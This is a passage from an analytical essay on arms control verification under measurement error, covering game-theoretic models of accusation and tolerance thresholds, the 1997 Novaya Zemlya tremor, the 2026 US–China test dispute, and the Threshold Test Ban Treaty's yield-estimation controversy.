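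In another of O'Neill's examples, a better monitoring system slightly increases cheating, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The observer uses the better system to be more cautious, which cuts wrongful accusations from 24 to 10 per cent of honest cases, while correct accusations barely fall. A right to drill for radioactivity after a suspicious tremor would improve a seismic network similarly. Drilling would almost eliminate false alarms but might miss some explosions.

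### Threats to accuse

Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, allowed for more kinds of partner. The inspector does not know whether it faces a state that always complies, one that always cheats, or one that cheats unless the risk of a challenge deters it. Suppose there is no chance of a determined cheat, and let *p* be the probability that the partner needs deterring. Set the value of accepting a compliant partner's conduct at 1, the value of accepting a violation at 0, and the value of wrongly challenging a compliant partner at *u*. An inspector who accepts everything averages 1 − *p*. One who sets a standard strict enough to deter, and correctly clears a compliant partner with probability *y*, averages *y* + (1 − *y*)*u*. Strict verification is therefore better than none when

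*p* > (1 − *y*)(1 − *u*).

Suppose the verification system wrongly challenges one compliant partner in ten, and each wrong challenge destroys half the value of the treaty. Verification is then worthwhile if the chance that the partner needs deterring is at least 5 per cent. Weissenberger finds that when the chance is near 5 per cent, the best policy is often a standard too lax to deter violations but strict enough to catch some of them.

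Weissenberger assumes that the inspector sticks to its announced standard, and O'Neill does not. In O'Neill's game, an observer who could bind itself to accuse after two-thirds of the new system's guilty signals, instead of 62 per cent, would stop all cheating and average 0.93. But the observer would then know that every accusation fell on an innocent state, and O'Neill sees no reason to expect a government to carry out such a threat unless something forces it to. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, also studied agreements without an outside enforcer and found a related paradox, that states use better verification technology less often.

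O'Neill and Weissenberger both model a single decision by a single inspector, who cannot cheat, ask for an explanation or wait for more data. The models do not distinguish small breaches from large ones, and they leave out anything that happens after an accusation. In a repeated relationship, a wrongful accusation may start a chain of reprisals. Counting the harm from those reprisals in V2 raises the level of belief a government should require before making an accusation. A breach left unanswered may encourage further cheating, which lowers V3 and therefore lowers the required level of belief.

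### The Kara Sea tremor of 1997

On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. The year before, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. Smith (1997) reported in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, a *Washington Post* article, that American satellites had photographed crews lowering equipment into the ground at the site and running cables to nearby buildings. One analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for earlier test preparations. Two days after the tremor, the CIA told senior officials that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test.

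The activity justified greater initial suspicion, but within about an hour, computers at an international data centre in Virginia had placed the tremor at sea, more than 60 miles from the islands. A committee of government specialists set aside the readings from Russia and Sweden because it considered the sensors poorly calibrated. It still concluded that the tremor had probably occurred at sea, but thought the test site possible. Then, through a mistake that officials could not explain, the alert placed the event firmly at the test site and gave the coordinates of an old Russian explosion. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint, and American diplomats delivered another in Moscow.

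Earthquakes shear rock along a fault, so they produce stronger shear waves, relative to compression waves, than explosions do. *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997) describes how a Norwegian seismologist compared the tremor's waves at a Finnish station with those of three past nuclear tests and found the pattern of an earthquake. The seismologist sent these results to the Pentagon on 21 August, a week before the suspicion reached the newspapers. Someone who had put the chance of a test at 50 per cent, and judged the combined evidence 100 times more likely if the tremor was an earthquake than if it was a test, should have lowered that chance to about 1 per cent.

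Past experience was also a reason for caution. According to Sykes, this was the fourth of five small tremors near Novaya Zemlya since 1986 that the Pentagon had treated as suspicious or hard to classify, and all five were earthquakes. Smith adds that experts expected the planned global network to sort through roughly 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. If one in a thousand looked like an explosion, there would be about 20 alarms a year even if no country tested a weapon.

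Washington was slow to withdraw the charge. The specialists formally began to back away from it only two weeks after the tremor, and in mid-October a White House official still told Smith that the event was more likely than not an explosion. In November the CIA (1997) released the finding of an outside panel that the event "was not nuclear", but the panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. One of the panel's four members, Eugene Herrin, had told Smith two weeks earlier that it was an earthquake. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* criticised the panel for evading the question and noted that a small aftershock, typical of an earthquake, had followed at the same place. Moscow said the activity at the site consisted of experiments without nuclear fission, which the treaty allows and which the United States had also carried out that summer.

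### The accusation against China

In early 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2026), which monitors the test ban, replied on 6 February that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test. Eleven days later it added that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and, by the estimated coordinates, about 60 kilometres from each other. The network can identify nuclear explosions down to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT. These events were far smaller, and the CTBTO said it could not assess their cause with confidence from its data alone.

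The State Department official Christopher Yeaw was much more certain. According to *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, a Reuters report carried by The Annapurna Express, he cited a magnitude of 2.75 at a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres away, and saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. He also suggested that China might have used decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. Orda.kz's *Earthquake Recorded in Kazakhstan in 2020 May Have Been China's Nuclear Test* quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson who dismissed the charge as "political manipulation" and said that China had not conducted nuclear tests. China's last declared test was in 1996.

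Decoupling makes the evidence harder to weigh because a decoupled test and a minor natural tremor would both give a faint signal. Faintness alone therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should leave each side about as suspicious as before. The waveform might distinguish the two, and Yeaw claimed to have seen additional data. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists the possibilities that the CTBTO's first statement left open: a test too small for the network to detect, a test that its data centre missed, or no test at all.

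Each government also suspects the other's motives. President Trump had already claimed in the autumn of 2025 that Russia and China were testing. That December, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* noted that the White House had produced no new information to support this. China called the 2026 accusation an excuse for the United States to resume testing. An on-site inspection could provide the kind of evidence that O'Neill's drilling example describes, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which still requires nine ratifications, including those of the United States and China.

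The two governments have since been discussing the matter in private amid American doubts about China's compliance, according to a September *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva (2026), summarising the same report, said that China had denied the charge and that the talks concerned risk reduction and new verification measures. Reuters's *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reported that on 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests. The experiment should help to fill the gap in the seismic record O'Neill pointed out.

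In October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the two countries were discussing visits to American national laboratories and equivalent Chinese facilities, an idea China had raised first. Such visits could make future activity easier to interpret, but they would probably not settle what happened in June 2020 unless they included access to Lop Nor.

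## Setting a threshold below which a breach goes unanswered

A government that monitors a treaty for decades must decide whether to respond to each new photograph or seismic reading, and the other side can learn from its past decisions. It therefore needs a rule it can apply each time. Under the simplest rule, a tolerance threshold, the government responds only when a reading exceeds the limit by more than a chosen margin.

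### Price wars without cheating

The standard model of such rules comes from economics. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it cannot tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

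In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and all of them know it, yet price wars break out whenever demand is weak enough. Green and Porter illustrate this with figures close to estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. If the price has a 2.5 per cent chance each week of falling below the trigger, and a price war lasts ten weeks, the firms go through about one price war a year.

The firms respond to low prices with punishment, even though everyone knows that no firm cheated, because if they ignored low prices, each could overproduce without risk and restraint would no longer be worthwhile. The punishment also sustains itself, because no firm gains by holding back output while the others compete.

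The same reasoning applies to an arms limit, with a monitoring reading in place of the price, measurement error in place of demand, and a temporary suspension of the limit in place of the price war. The economist Chisik adapted the model to trade agreements, where outside shocks can set off disputes even when neither country wants to abandon the agreement. The model fits arms control less well. The firms must all see the same signal to know whether they are supposed to be cooperating or competing, but a satellite reading is usually secret, so the other side may not know why the limit has been suspended. The firms also know that their partners are honest, whereas a government may read each alarm as a sign of bad faith and refuse to resume the limit.

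### Three thresholds for one treaty

Suppose a treaty limits state B to 500 launchers, and state A estimates B's total once a year. The estimates follow a normal distribution around the true number with a standard error of 10, so about two-thirds of them fall within 10 of the truth. An honest B has exactly 500 launchers, and a cheating B has 520. A could set its threshold for responding at 510, 520 or 530, which are 1, 2 and 3 standard errors over the limit.

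Let *p* be the chance of a response when B complies and *q* the chance when B cheats. Let *G* be B's gain from cheating and *L* its loss from a response. Cheating brings B *G* − *qL* on average, and complying brings −*pL*, so B complies if

(*q* − *p*)*L* > *G*.

Only the difference between the two chances deters B, as in the earlier calculation for forgiveness. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe the same result in the economic theory of law enforcement, where convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one.

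| A responds above | False alarms (*p*) | Cheating caught (*q*) | *L* must exceed | Suspension needed | Share of years suspended if B complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510 | 15.9% | 84% | 1.5*G* | 3 years | 32% |
| 520 | 2.3% | 50% | 2.1*G* | 3 years | 6% |
| 530 | 0.13% | 16% | 6.4*G* | 12 years | 2% |

In the last two columns, A responds by suspending the treaty, so both sides stop complying for a fixed number of years. The payoffs are from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which B gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 in each year of suspension. B is assumed to value next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's.

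In this example, a threshold of 510 is a poor choice because it requires the same three-year suspension as 520 but interrupts an honest relationship seven times as often. Each row of the table is a point on the identification curve. Moving from 510 to 520 cuts false alarms by 86 per cent but the detection of cheating by only 41 per cent, whereas random forgiveness would cut both by the same proportion.

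A threshold of 530 reduces false alarms further, but deterring cheating then requires a much heavier penalty. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) argues that when information about compliance is poor, states do better to demand more evidence and raise the penalty than to punish lightly on weak evidence. The economist David Pearce, in a passage reproduced in *green porter model and aps1986* (yyasuda, 2010), similarly argues that punishing more outcomes more mildly usually wastes some of the gains from cooperation, because it separates good behaviour from bad less well.

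The penalty has a ceiling, however. If A's only sanction is to stop complying, the most it can take from B is the remaining value of the treaty. Let *D* be the difference to B, from a given year onwards, between having the treaty and having lost it for good. The treaty is worth 2 a year and survives into the next year with probability 1 − *p*. If B values next year at a fraction δ of this one, then *D* = 2 + δ(1 − *p*)*D*. The loss begins the year after the reading, so *L* = δ*D*. Substituting this and *G* = 2 into the deterrence condition, and treating equality as enough, gives

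δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q* − 2*p*).

With perfect monitoring, A's threat to end the treaty permanently deters B from cheating only if B values next year at least half as much as this year, the same requirement as earlier. This minimum rises to 0.66 for a threshold of 510, 0.69 for 520 and 0.87 for 530. If B valued next year only 0.8 times as much as this year, even this threat would not deter cheating at the 530 threshold.

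B must also believe the threat. A twelve-year suspension would hurt A too, and both governments would have reason to end it early, especially if they suspected a measurement error. If B expected A to relent after three years, B would gain by cheating at the 530 threshold. A could add penalties from outside the treaty, and Downs mentions fines, the withdrawal of diplomats and a halt to talks on other subjects. A could also use inspections, which can lower *G* and raise *q* together. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* includes in its framework their effects on both a violator's gain from evasion and the chance of detection.

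Some evidence suggests that governments consider the gain from cheating when they design agreements. Downs and two colleagues examined fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. The agreements that had changed behaviour most tended to have the strongest enforcement provisions, with a correlation of 0.74. Downs calls the measure of behavioural change crude. Strong enforcement may also have caused some of the change, so the correlation does not prove that negotiators matched penalties to the gain from cheating.

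States can instead settle for a less ambitious agreement. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, found that a cartel with imperfect information should produce more than the amount that would maximise its joint profits in a single period. As demand becomes noisier, it should produce the same amount or more. This lowers its profits in normal times, but it also makes members less tempted to cheat, so the cartel needs fewer or shorter price wars. In arms control, poor monitoring would similarly favour a higher limit on launchers. Fearon reports a related argument, that states make agreements only as deep as they expect they can enforce.

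### Using up the allowance

The main objection to a tolerance threshold is that a cheat can go right up to it. If A measured perfectly and responded only to counts above 520, B could keep 520 launchers indefinitely. With measurement error, keeping 520 would be riskier because half of A's estimates would exceed the threshold, but B might still be tempted to exceed the limit by a smaller amount.

Suppose B's gain is proportional to its excess, and A sets the penalty at 2.1*G*, just enough to deter an excess of 20 launchers. Five extra launchers bring B a quarter of *G* but raise the chance of a response only from 2.3 to 6.7 per cent, an expected loss of about 9 per cent of *G*. B does best with an excess of ten, for a net gain of about a fifth of *G*. To make even one extra launcher unprofitable, A would need a penalty of about 2*G* at a threshold of 510, 8*G* at 520 and 97*G* at 530. Green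 and Porter state their condition in these marginal terms, requiring that the added risk of a price war exactly offset the gain from producing a little more. A penalty that deters one large breach may thus leave small ones profitable, and this problem grows quickly as the threshold rises.

Tolerance can also make honest governments careless. Downs points out that a state's ability to comply depends partly on how closely its leaders supervise the officials responsible, and leaders supervise more closely when a failure would hurt them. A country's rate of accidents is therefore not fixed. If A overlooks every breach that looks like a subordinate's mistake, B's leaders have less reason to prevent such mistakes.

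The speculation about Soviet radars that Chayes and Chayes reported describes exploitation in small steps. Breaches can also continue for a long time. The National Institute for Public Policy (2018) chose four cases of undisputed violations that lasted for years, including Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty's disarmament clauses between 1919 and 1935.

Governments do not always use the full allowance that an agreement gives them. Many trade agreements set only a maximum for each tariff, and Bagwell (2009), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Private Information*, notes that governments sometimes charge less, as his model predicts. In the same model, a low tariff can reveal that a government is weak and unlikely to retaliate effectively, so a weak government may hide this by setting a higher tariff than it wants. A state might build up to a launcher allowance for the same reason,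 even if the launchers had little military value. Tariffs are also easier to reverse than deployments, so the comparison gives only limited reassurance that states would stay below an arms limit.

### Protecting a threshold from abuse

A state can judge the other side's record over many periods as well as each reading. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, considers a tax authority that finds undeclared income and cannot tell evasion from an oversight. If it excuses oversights, people will evade deliberately. When it deals with the same person repeatedly, it can limit punishment to people whose rate of offences exceeds the rate expected from accidents plus a margin for bad luck. The margin shrinks as the record grows.

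If accidents cause a breach at one inspection in ten, and A allows a margin of two standard deviations above the expected number, A would tolerate up to two breaches in 10 inspections, 16 in 100 and 118 in 1,000. As the number of inspections rises from 10 to 1,000, the share at which B could commit deliberate breaches unnoticed falls from 10 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

Averaging has a similar effect on small excesses. If B always keeps ten launchers too many, A's average estimate over four years has a standard error of 5, so the excess is two standard errors. With the same 2.3 per cent risk of a false alarm, a test of the average detects the excess half the time after four years and 84 per cent of the time after nine. An excess of five takes 16 and 36 years to reach the same rates, which may be too slow to be useful. Averaging also assumes that A's errors are independent. If A's method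 always counts five launchers too many, a compliant B appears to have five extra, and a longer record makes A more confident in that wrong conclusion.

Keeping the threshold secret adds little to deterrence. Suppose B knows only that A is equally likely to use a threshold of 510, 520 or 530. Ten extra launchers then raise the chance of a response by 17 percentage points, compared with 14 under a known threshold of 520. For twenty extra launchers the increase is 44 points instead of 48, so secrecy slightly weakens deterrence of the larger breach. The effect is small because measurement error already leaves B unsure whether a breach will set off a response. Secrecy would matter more if monitoring were very accurate, because B could otherwise stop just short of the threshold. But it makes the problem of the shared signal worse, because B would not know what A had seen or what A considered serious.

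The best protection is to set the legal limit well below the level that would be dangerous. A breach is militarily significant if it is large enough to change the military balance before the other side could respond. Suppose B would need 560 launchers for that. If the treaty sets the limit at 500, A can wait for an estimate above 530 before responding and still have a 99.9 per cent chance of catching B in any year when it has 560. A smaller excess may escape notice for years, but it does A little harm and B little good, so B's gain from creeping upwards is no longer proportional to the number of launchers. A must keep measuring from 500, because if it starts to treat last year's tolerated 530 as normal, B can repeat the process from there.

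Such a margin requires both sides to give up launchers they could safely have kept. Each side is also more tempted to exceed the limit the further it lies below what that side wants, so Porter's cartel chooses a looser limit when information is poor. The limit and the monitoring therefore depend on each other. *Deterrence and the design of treaty verification systems* (Weissenberger, 1992) offers a method for choosing them together, using underground nuclear tests as the example.

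### Weak penalties and escape clauses

Downs and Rocke argue in *Optimal Imperfection?* that governments may prefer an agreement with penalties light enough that they can sometimes break it on purpose, unlike the ideal discussed so far, which neither side deliberately breaks. Their main case is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, whose weak enforcement had puzzled game theorists. As Downs later summarised the argument, governments expected free trade to benefit them in most years, but knew that refusing to protect domestic industries in a severe recession might be politically very damaging. They could not specify those conditions in advance, and they feared that rivals would abuse a clause allowing breaches on demand. They therefore chose penalties that would discourage frequent breaches without preventing the ones they would need most.

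For example, suppose raising a tariff is worth 1 to a government in an ordinary year and 6 in a recession, and costs its partner 3. If the government expects to pay its partner 4 in compensation, it complies in ordinary years and raises the tariff in a recession, which leaves it better off by 2 and its partner by 1. An expected payment of 7 would prevent the tariff in both cases, and the two governments would lose that joint gain of 3. The argument assumes that the breach benefits one side more than it harms the other, which is plausible for a temporary tariff but less so for a hidden missile.

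Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, ask whether governments can get the same flexibility openly. An escape clause lets a state temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement, provided it accepts a penalty. In their model, political pressure for protection changes unpredictably from one period to the next. A government complies when its gain from protection is smaller than the penalty. When the gain is larger, it invokes the clause, accepts the penalty, and returns to compliance in the next period. But if the gain and the penalty are both large enough, it abandons the agreement permanently.

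If using the clause costs too little, governments use it constantly and cooperate little. If it costs too much, they never use it, and the agreement collapses at the first severe shock. With a moderate cost, the two governments do at least as well as they would without a clause. Governments pay voluntarily to keep their reputation as cooperators, so the international institution only has to confirm that they have paid.

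The record of GATT fits the prediction that governments use an escape clause less often when using it is more burdensome. Governments invoked GATT's main escape clause, which entitled exporters to compensation or retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the less burdensome anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times between 1970 and the mid-1990s. Negotiators later reduced the burden of using the main clause by ruling out retaliation for the first three years. Rosendorff and Milner leave a systematic test of their theory to later work.

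They also observe that the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and most of the SALT agreements allowed some form of withdrawal or had time limits, but did not allow temporary suspension. They argue that this is because unexpected domestic pressure matters less in arms control, where the public and interest groups are less involved and the military often helps to negotiate the terms. The danger of a breach may be just as important, because a year without missile limits may give the other side a lasting advantage, whereas a partner can recover from a year of high tariffs.

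An escape clause is meant for a government that knows it is about to break a rule, so it cannot help with an accident the government has not noticed. A treaty could set a penalty for accidents that a state discovers and reports itself. If a battalion brought two launchers too many into a restricted area, its government might report the mistake, withdraw them and scrap another launcher. This would let an honest state correct an error without putting the treaty at risk, and a cheat would gain little from reporting its own breach. The penalty would have to stay low, because a government will hide a mistake if it expects to lose more by reporting it than it risks by concealing it.

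## Allowances for error written into treaties

A tolerance threshold can be one government's private policy or a written agreement between the parties. American and Soviet negotiators wrote one down in the 1970s for a limit that neither side could be certain of keeping. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

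### The "mistakes" understanding

Ifft, who was deputy to the chief American negotiator, recalls in his account of the talks, *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, that even the people who tested the weapons could not predict or measure yields precisely. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet officials responded in the spring of 1974 by suggesting a "mistakes" understanding for occasional, minor, unintended breaches. The two sides discussed it that autumn and again in the spring of 1976.

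In an understanding on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each would make every effort to comply, but that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation. Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added a reservation, telling the Soviet Union that it would review each slight breach carefully to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the treaty's limits. The Ford administration sent the understanding to the Senate with the treaty in July 1976.

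The negotiators gave a number only for how many breaches were allowed. They did not define "slight", so 155 kilotons presumably qualified and 300 did not, but nobody could say where between them the limit was. They also did not explain how an observer would establish that a breach was unintended. The American reservation partly made up for this by relying on the record over time, much as Rubinstein's tax authority does when it cannot tell evasion from oversight.

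*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, warns that a state could use the allowance to cheat by explaining away a rare test slightly over the limit as a bad prediction. Its remedy is to choose a limit at which slightly larger tests have no special military value.

### The tester's error and the observer's error

The understanding covered the tester's error, the difference between the yield that weapon designers predict and the yield they get. The difference can be large with a new design. The American Bravo test of 1954 produced 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers expected. After a test, the testers can measure the yield to within about 10 per cent by radiochemical analysis, so a government that has accidentally gone well over the limit will know it.

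A government can also reduce the risk by aiming below the limit. Suppose yields vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and a state conducts ten large tests a year. If it aims at the 150-kiloton limit, about five will exceed it. If it aims at 135, it can expect one or two breaches a year, and if it aims at 125, about one every three years. On these invented figures, the allowance let an honest state aim some 10 kilotons closer to the limit than it could have if every breach counted, but not at the limit itself.

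The observer's error is the difference between the actual yield and another country's estimate of it. American seismologists had to estimate Soviet yields from waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. They expressed their accuracy as a factor, where a factor of 2 means that the true yield has a 95 per cent chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a factor of 2 was commonly reported for American estimates of Soviet tests. The Office thought seismologists could reduce this factor to 1.5 or 1.6 by combining several types of wave, and to 1.3 if they could calibrate their methods on Soviet explosions of known yield.

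These factors determine how often a legal test will look illegal. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a factor *F* corresponds to a standard deviation of ln *F*/1.96. For a factor of 2 this is 0.354. A reading of 200 kilotons from a 150-kiloton test is too high by ln(200/150), or 0.288, which is 0.81 standard deviations. Such a test would therefore read above 200 kilotons 21 per cent of the time. At a factor of 1.3, the same reading is 2.15 standard deviations too high, and the test would read above 200 kilotons 1.6 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for an observer who objects only to readings above 200 kilotons.

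| Accuracy (95% confidence) | 150-kiloton test read above 200 | 225-kiloton test read below 200 | 300-kiloton test read below 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 21% | 37% | 13% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 8% | 28% | 2.5% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 1.6% | 19% | 0.1% |

If yield estimates were uncertain by a factor of 2, a state that carried out ten tests a year at exactly 150 kilotons would produce about five readings above the limit and two above 200 kilotons, without breaking the treaty. The understanding made no provision for such readings. It excused a small number of real breaches, which only the testing state could count with any accuracy, while the observing state saw a larger number of apparent ones.

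The Office of Technology Assessment compared enforcing the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where the police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but act on one above 65. It thought that, by the same standard, an estimate of 180 to 190 kilotons would show that a violation had probably taken place. This seems too strict for the less accurate method of estimating yields, which has an uncertainty factor of 2. With that method, 25 to 30 per cent of tests at exactly 150 kilotons would give estimates above 180 to 190 kilotons, compared with 4 to 9 per cent at a factor of 1.3.

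Officials also exaggerated what a cheat could gain from the uncertainty. In 1987 the Defense Department told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of giving a reading of 150 or less, and the chance of three such tests all doing so was about 1 in 64,000. A cheat could not predict the direction of the random error, and a 300-kiloton test might just as easily be measured at 450 kilotons.

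That reassurance applies only to random errors, which differ from one test to the next. A systematic error shifts every reading in the same direction, so a cheating state that knew about it could exploit it, and an honest state could appear guilty test after test. The dispute in the United States over Soviet compliance was about a systematic error.

### Converting a tremor into a yield

Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They first measure the height of a wave on the seismogram and convert it into a magnitude, which is a logarithmic scale. They then use a formula of the form

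magnitude = *A* + *B* log(yield) + bias correction,

where *A* and *B* come from explosions of known yield. For American officials these were mostly tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on cold, old rock that transmits waves well, so the same explosion gives a larger signal there. The bias correction allows for the difference.

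A small change in the correction makes a large difference to the estimated yield. The two sites differed by 0.3 to 0.4 on the magnitude scale. The American value of *B* was secret, but if it was 0.8, leaving out a correction of 0.35 would make a Soviet test of 150 kilotons look like one of about 410. A correction that was too small by 0.1 would make every 150-kiloton test look like one of 200.

The United States applied no correction until 1977, when the Carter administration introduced one that roughly halved its estimates of Soviet yields. Critics suspected that it had changed the method to avoid a confrontation. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, made the case that Moscow was cheating. It counted 15 Soviet tests since 1978 that appeared substantially above 150 kilotons.

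The institute's best argument compared Soviet tests with one another, so it did not depend on knowing the right correction for bias. Waves from tests at the same site pass through the same rock, so any bias affects them equally and seismologists can compare their sizes reliably. The tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of 1976 to 1978. The institute argued that either the later tests had exceeded the limit or the Soviet Union had spent more than two years testing at less than half the yield the treaty allowed, which the institute found hard to believe.

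The comparison supports the claim that yields went up, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that Soviet testers would always test at the highest yield permitted. The Office of Technology Assessment reported other possible explanations. The largest tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union might have moved its high-yield tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

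President Reagan nevertheless told Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union had likely broken the yield limit. The fact sheet accompanying his message (Reagan Library, 1984) cites the allowance for one or two slight breaches a year. In it, the administration also conceded that the evidence was ambiguous and that it had been unable to reach a definitive conclusion. The finding stayed in the government's compliance reports for years.

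Many seismologists disagreed. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for the geology. In calculations that the Office of Technology Assessment reproduced, Sykes and colleagues used a correction of 0.35 and found that the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons. With a smaller correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests by the same method. Statistical studies of the whole series suggested that Soviet testers were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

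Government agencies were also divided in 1987 over whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, Hafemeister recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not believe it had, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of Defense's office did. They disagreed about the bias correction. Reagan broke the tie by repeating the charge. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, thought the process had become political because finding a violation eased the pressure on Washington to accept a complete test ban.

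The choice of correction also decided whether the "mistakes" understanding applied. The Heritage Foundation counted 15 tests over the limit in about six years, or two or three a year, at up to twice the limit, so they were neither rare nor slight. The Office of Technology Assessment counted ten, less than one a year, and measurement error could explain them all. An allowance for a set number of breaches was of little use to governments that could not agree on how to count them. Ifft writes that, as far as he knows, it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded 150 kilotons, by accident or on purpose, and how often the United States did so by accident.

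### Measuring at the test site

As a partial remedy, the treaty already required each side to give the other the yields of past explosions and details of the rock at its test sites, which would have helped to settle the correction. But this exchange depended on ratification, which the Senate withheld partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. From 1976 both countries observed the limit without exchanging the data meant to help check it. Critics added that the Soviet Union could supply false yields, and the original treaty provided no independent way to test them.

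The United States and the Soviet Union resolved their impasse over verification after 1986, when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to improve it before taking further steps on testing. The new method, known as CORRTEX, requires observers to lower a cable into a hole drilled near the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, so observers can calculate the wave's speed from how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster wave, which lets them estimate the yield without relying on distant seismic stations. Each side tried the method at the other's test site in the late summer of 1988.

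A new protocol, agreed in June 1990, allowed each side to use this cable method on any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and to carry out on-site inspections of tests above 35 kilotons. It also gave them seismic stations on each other's territory. These rights depended on the yield the tester declared in advance, but lying about it would have been risky. To avoid the cable measurement, a state would have had to declare a 150-kiloton test as 50 kilotons or less. Even a distant observer whose estimates were uncertain by a factor of 2 would make a threefold error like that only about once in a thousand tests.

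The United States withdrew its charge in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. According to Hafemeister, the cable measurements in Kazakhstan made this politically possible by vindicating seismologists who had long argued for a larger correction. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992, but American teams never had the chance to do the same because Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in 1991.

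CORRTEX was claimed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, which would reduce the chance of a legal test giving a reading above 200 kilotons from 21 per cent to under 2 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that seismology could match this accuracy once the sites had been calibrated, without foreign teams at every large test. It also noted that American officials had considered a factor of 2 adequate in 1974, and that many people suspected 1.3 had become the new requirement only because CORRTEX could meet it.

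### Leaks under the 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which moved American and Soviet tests underground, had no allowance for error. It prohibited any explosion that "causes radioactive debris to be present" outside the territory of the state that carried it out. The text set no minimum quantity and made no exception for accidents, so a trace of radioactive gas that leaked from a cracked test shaft and crossed the border was as much a breach as an open-air explosion. Such leaks became easier to prove as instruments improved and could detect smaller traces.

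Underground tests by both countries sent debris across borders, and each accused the other of violations. The Office of Technology Assessment classed these leaks as technical violations because they brought no strategic advantage, but said they were material violations if the treaty's purpose was to protect the environment. In *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), the office described the working rule that nobody should detect debris outside the testing country's territory. It also mentioned the allowance for slight breaches of the 150-kiloton limit, but there was no equivalent for leaks.

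Governments themselves chose to be tolerant. The Johnson administration announced a technical violation, and the Carter administration later described Soviet leaks as "not clear violations". Neither side abandoned the treaty. The Heritage Foundation argued that this leniency showed the Soviet Union that the United States would not insist on strict compliance, and encouraged it to exceed the yield limit later. The second claim is weak because it is doubtful that the Soviet Union exceeded the limit at all. But leniency may have made Soviet testers less careful about leaks. In *NSDD 161*, a directive covering Soviet compliance through 1984, the Reagan administration complained that the Soviet Union had failed to take the necessary precautions despite numerous American protests.

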